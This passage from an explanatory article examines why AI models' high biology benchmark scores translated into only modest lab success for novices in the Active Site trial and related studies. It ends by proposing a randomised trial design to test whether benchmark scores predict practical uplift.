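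Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The model group reached 21 of them at a higher rate than the comparison group, with final success in cloning the only exception. Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps. Both counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started, by finding a method and a list of materials, more than they helped them finish.

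### Wrong advice about cloning

Cloning was the only task on which the group using models did worse, and how to interpret the whole trial depends on why. If participants got good advice but lacked the manual skill to follow it, written tests would be missing that skill. If the advice was bad, the models were less capable in practice than their test scores suggested.

Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them, which can be done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to make both plasmids. The difficulty therefore appeared to lie in the hands-on work.

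SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

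In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). A beginner who follows such an answer may lose several days before a failed experiment reveals the mistake.

This means tacit knowledge explains less of the trial's result. But wrong advice from a model can't explain all of it either, because the internet group had no model and only 14 of its 76 people managed the cloning task. The 41% also comes from the people who chose correctly, and they may have been more careful at the bench too.

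Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task (32%), double the actual rate. This estimate is optimistic, and no one appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models that could test it.

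### Other studies of people using models

Hong and colleagues note that hands-on laboratory studies before this trial typically had ten participants or fewer, or covered only a short piece of work. With five people in each group, even four successes against one would arise by chance about one time in ten. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no biology lab experience attempted a common but complex procedure, using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. A pilot is better suited to showing how people use a model and where they get stuck than to measuring how much it helps.

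The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers both written help and laboratory work. On open-ended troubleshooting questions in biology, PhD-level experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%. In a separate study, the odds that people without a scientific background would write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone.

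The trends report gives an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference between groups when success is common, so the effect on the share of people who succeed depends on the internet group's success rate. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the model group had, which is 2.7 times the share. The effect is still much larger than any in the Active Site trial, and the lower limit of the odds ratio's interval is 2.8. The most likely reason is that the task ends with a document, which models are good at writing, and a participant can hand in a model's protocol without understanding all of it.

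The institute scored these protocols on a 10-point rubric, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. To validate the scores, it then had a selection of the protocols tested in a wet lab. This is the closest published check of whether model-written instructions work in the lab. Some do, but a rubric could still pass many protocols that would fail. Testing a random sample from each level of the rubric, including the low scores, would show how well it separates protocols that work from those that fail.

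In its internal laboratory studies, the institute found that beginners could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in cell culture. The two findings may not conflict, because Hong and colleagues' estimate was imprecise: the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit. Neither finding shows that using a model more causes success. Diligent people may use a model more and also work more carefully, and people whose cells keep dying may use it more because they need help.

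### A model's score, a user's gain and a successful experiment

These studies measure three different quantities: the model's score on a written test, the change in a person's chance of success when they use the model, and the chance that the experiment works, regardless of how much the person or the model contributed.

On VCT, beginners using language models scored far below models working alone, even though the test involves no laboratory work. The Hindustan Times reports that expert virologists averaged 22%, beginners using language models scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61%. Some of the gap between the beginners and the models may be due to newer models in the last group. But a person who copied a good model's answers would have matched its score, so many beginners must have worded their questions badly, trusted a wrong answer or overruled a right one.

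Scale Labs, which ran the study of beginners with SecureBio and two universities, also reports that people with models consistently beat those limited to internet search. That comparison measures the gain from using a model, whereas the 28% alone includes whatever the beginners could have found without one.

People using models can have a high success rate at a task even when the models add little. In the Active Site trial, 82% of the model group succeeded at pipetting, but so did 78% of the internet group, so the models can account for very little of that success. For virus production, the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's was among the largest in the trial, but more than four out of five people in the model group still failed.

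For a model used as a research assistant, the benefit to trained scientists matters most, and a trial with beginners doesn't measure it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can make better use of a model's suggestions, but experts also need less help with routine work, so they could gain more or less than beginners.

### Where the help gets lost

A large rise in a model's test scores can produce only a small change in the laboratory, because a right answer is just one of the steps needed to save a failed experiment. Suppose a student's yeast PCR gives a blank gel because the enzyme settled at the bottom of the tube. The student has to ask the model about it, describe what happened well enough, receive the right answer, believe it, and carry out the remedy properly. If the chance of the right answer is 83% and each of the other four steps has a 70% chance of going well, about 20% of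 failed experiments are saved. A model that was always right would raise that only to 24%. The 70% figure is invented, and a better model would also improve some of the other steps, for example by prompting the student for missing details.

A student may assume that a DNA sample is bad and spend a week preparing more without asking whether something else is wrong. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench) tests whether AI agents can work out for themselves what needs attention. It gives them records from real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to the point of a decision, without saying which evidence matters, and asks for the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary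 knowledge. There are only 20 tasks, and the criteria follow what one lab decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice. Still, the result fits the idea that models can often answer questions they don't raise themselves.

Even when people ask for help, they may describe the failure poorly. A student might write "my PCR didn't work" without mentioning whether the gel was blank or had extra bands, and 40% of the Active Site participants with models never uploaded an image. Even an image may not be enough. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, noted that everyday work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built on figures selected for scientific papers may miss. A published gel is usually the clearest one the scientists had, while a beginner's gel may be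 blurred, overloaded and missing a control.

Manual skill is the part of practical competence that written tests are least able to measure. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study of how AI could help scientists with physical work, one scientist said that some things are invisible to the eye and "you have to train your muscle memory". Others mentioned unsteady hands and lapses of attention. Several wanted an assistant that would interrupt when they were about to make a serious mistake, which a chat program can't do if it only sees what the user types. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. More than half of the internet group kept their cells alive through all three rounds, which shows that people can learn some supposedly tacit know-how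 without a teacher.

Equipment causes failures that a model reading only the protocol will miss. The Active Site participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory without training on the instruments. They did not have to buy materials or set up a lab, so the trial provides little evidence of how well models would help with either task.

Finally, small mistakes add up over many steps. If each step in a 20-step protocol has a 95% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the experiment, the chance of success is

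0.95²⁰ = 36%.

If the model's advice raised the success rate of every step to 97%, the overall success rate would rise to 54%, so a small gain at each step can produce a large gain overall. If the advice improved only the ten planning steps and not the ten handling steps, the overall rate would rise only to 44%.

Models have the same difficulty when they plan whole experiments. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra produced an acceptable plan for 27% of cloning protocol tasks, although models could work through many of the individual operations correctly. It failed all ten attempts on 14 of the 50 tasks. The failures were seldom due to missing basic knowledge, and often came from omitting a check that an experienced biologist would make routinely. Questions that plant one error in an otherwise sound protocol don't reveal this weakness, because the model doesn't have to work out the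 other steps itself.

### A study that would test prediction directly

The Active Site trial shows that high benchmark scores did not guarantee a large benefit. It can't show whether models with higher protocol scores help more, because participants switched freely between models. Testing that would require randomly assigning each participant to one of several models.

One such study might use eight models of widely varying ability, including some older ones. Before the trial, evaluators would score the models on open-ended protocol questions, a fact-recall test and a general exam. They would then randomly assign beginners to one of the models or to the internet alone, and give them routine, harmless tasks such as the yeast PCR, some with a fault planted in the protocol. Assessors who did not know the assignments would measure the DNA each person produced. If protocol scores measure practical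 competence, they should predict the eight groups' success rates better than recall scores do, and should still predict them after controlling for general ability.

The internet group is needed to measure how much each model helps. The models could be ranked without it, because each model's gain is measured against the same group. The group's success rate also shows whether a task is suitable. If 80% of people complete a task without a model, there is little room for any model to help, and if only 5% do, there will be too few successes to compare.

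For prediction, the number of models matters as well as the number of people. With four models, the correlation between test scores and success rates would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. With eight, it would have to exceed 0.71. Random error in the success rates also weakens the correlation. If *V* is the variance of the models' true success rates and *E* the variance due to chance, a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of only about

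√(*V* / (*V* + *E*)).

Suppose the models' true success rates are near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 75 people for each model, about as many as in each Active Site group, the sampling variance *E* is larger than the variance in true success rates *V*. A perfect benchmark would then have an expected correlation of about 0.65 with the measured success rates, and the correlation would usually not be statistically significant. With 300 results for each model, the expected correlation rises to about 0.87.

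Recruiting 2,400 people for eight weeks is unrealistic, but short tasks would make the numbers manageable. If 300 people each did eight half-day tasks, using a different model for each in random order, every model would have 300 results. Comparing the same person's results with different models would also remove much of the variation in skill between people. However, people learn from one task to the next, so advice from a good model on Monday may improve their work with a poor one on Tuesday. Random ordering would spread this effect evenly across the models, but the effect would still make them look more alike than they are.

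Two extra groups would help to explain a weak correlation. In one, an experienced biologist would watch the beginner and write the questions to the model. If success rose sharply, the main problem would be how beginners ask questions and describe their work. In the other, beginners would get a correct, detailed protocol and no model. Their failures would show how much goes wrong even when the instructions are right.

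A cheaper experiment could leave out beginners. Evaluators would give each model 50 faulty PCR protocols to correct. A trained technician would then run every suggested correction without knowing its source, alongside the original protocol and the uncorrected version. This would measure whether the model's advice works in skilled hands. It would also settle some of the arguments about marking, because a gel can show whether annealing at 56 °C works as well as the 60 °C in the answer key.

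METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It regards finding people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. It also says that adding another model is straightforward because most costs are fixed. The cost of setting up a laboratory is fixed, but dividing the same participants among more models leaves fewer for each and makes every comparison less precise.

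Timing is harder to fix, because four frontier models came out while the trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks can be trusted between trials. A study of whether benchmark scores predict lab results could tolerate some delay, because researchers can measure that relationship even with outdated models. But the relationship might change as people get better at using models, or as models start to receive live video of the work, so one trial would not validate a benchmark permanently.
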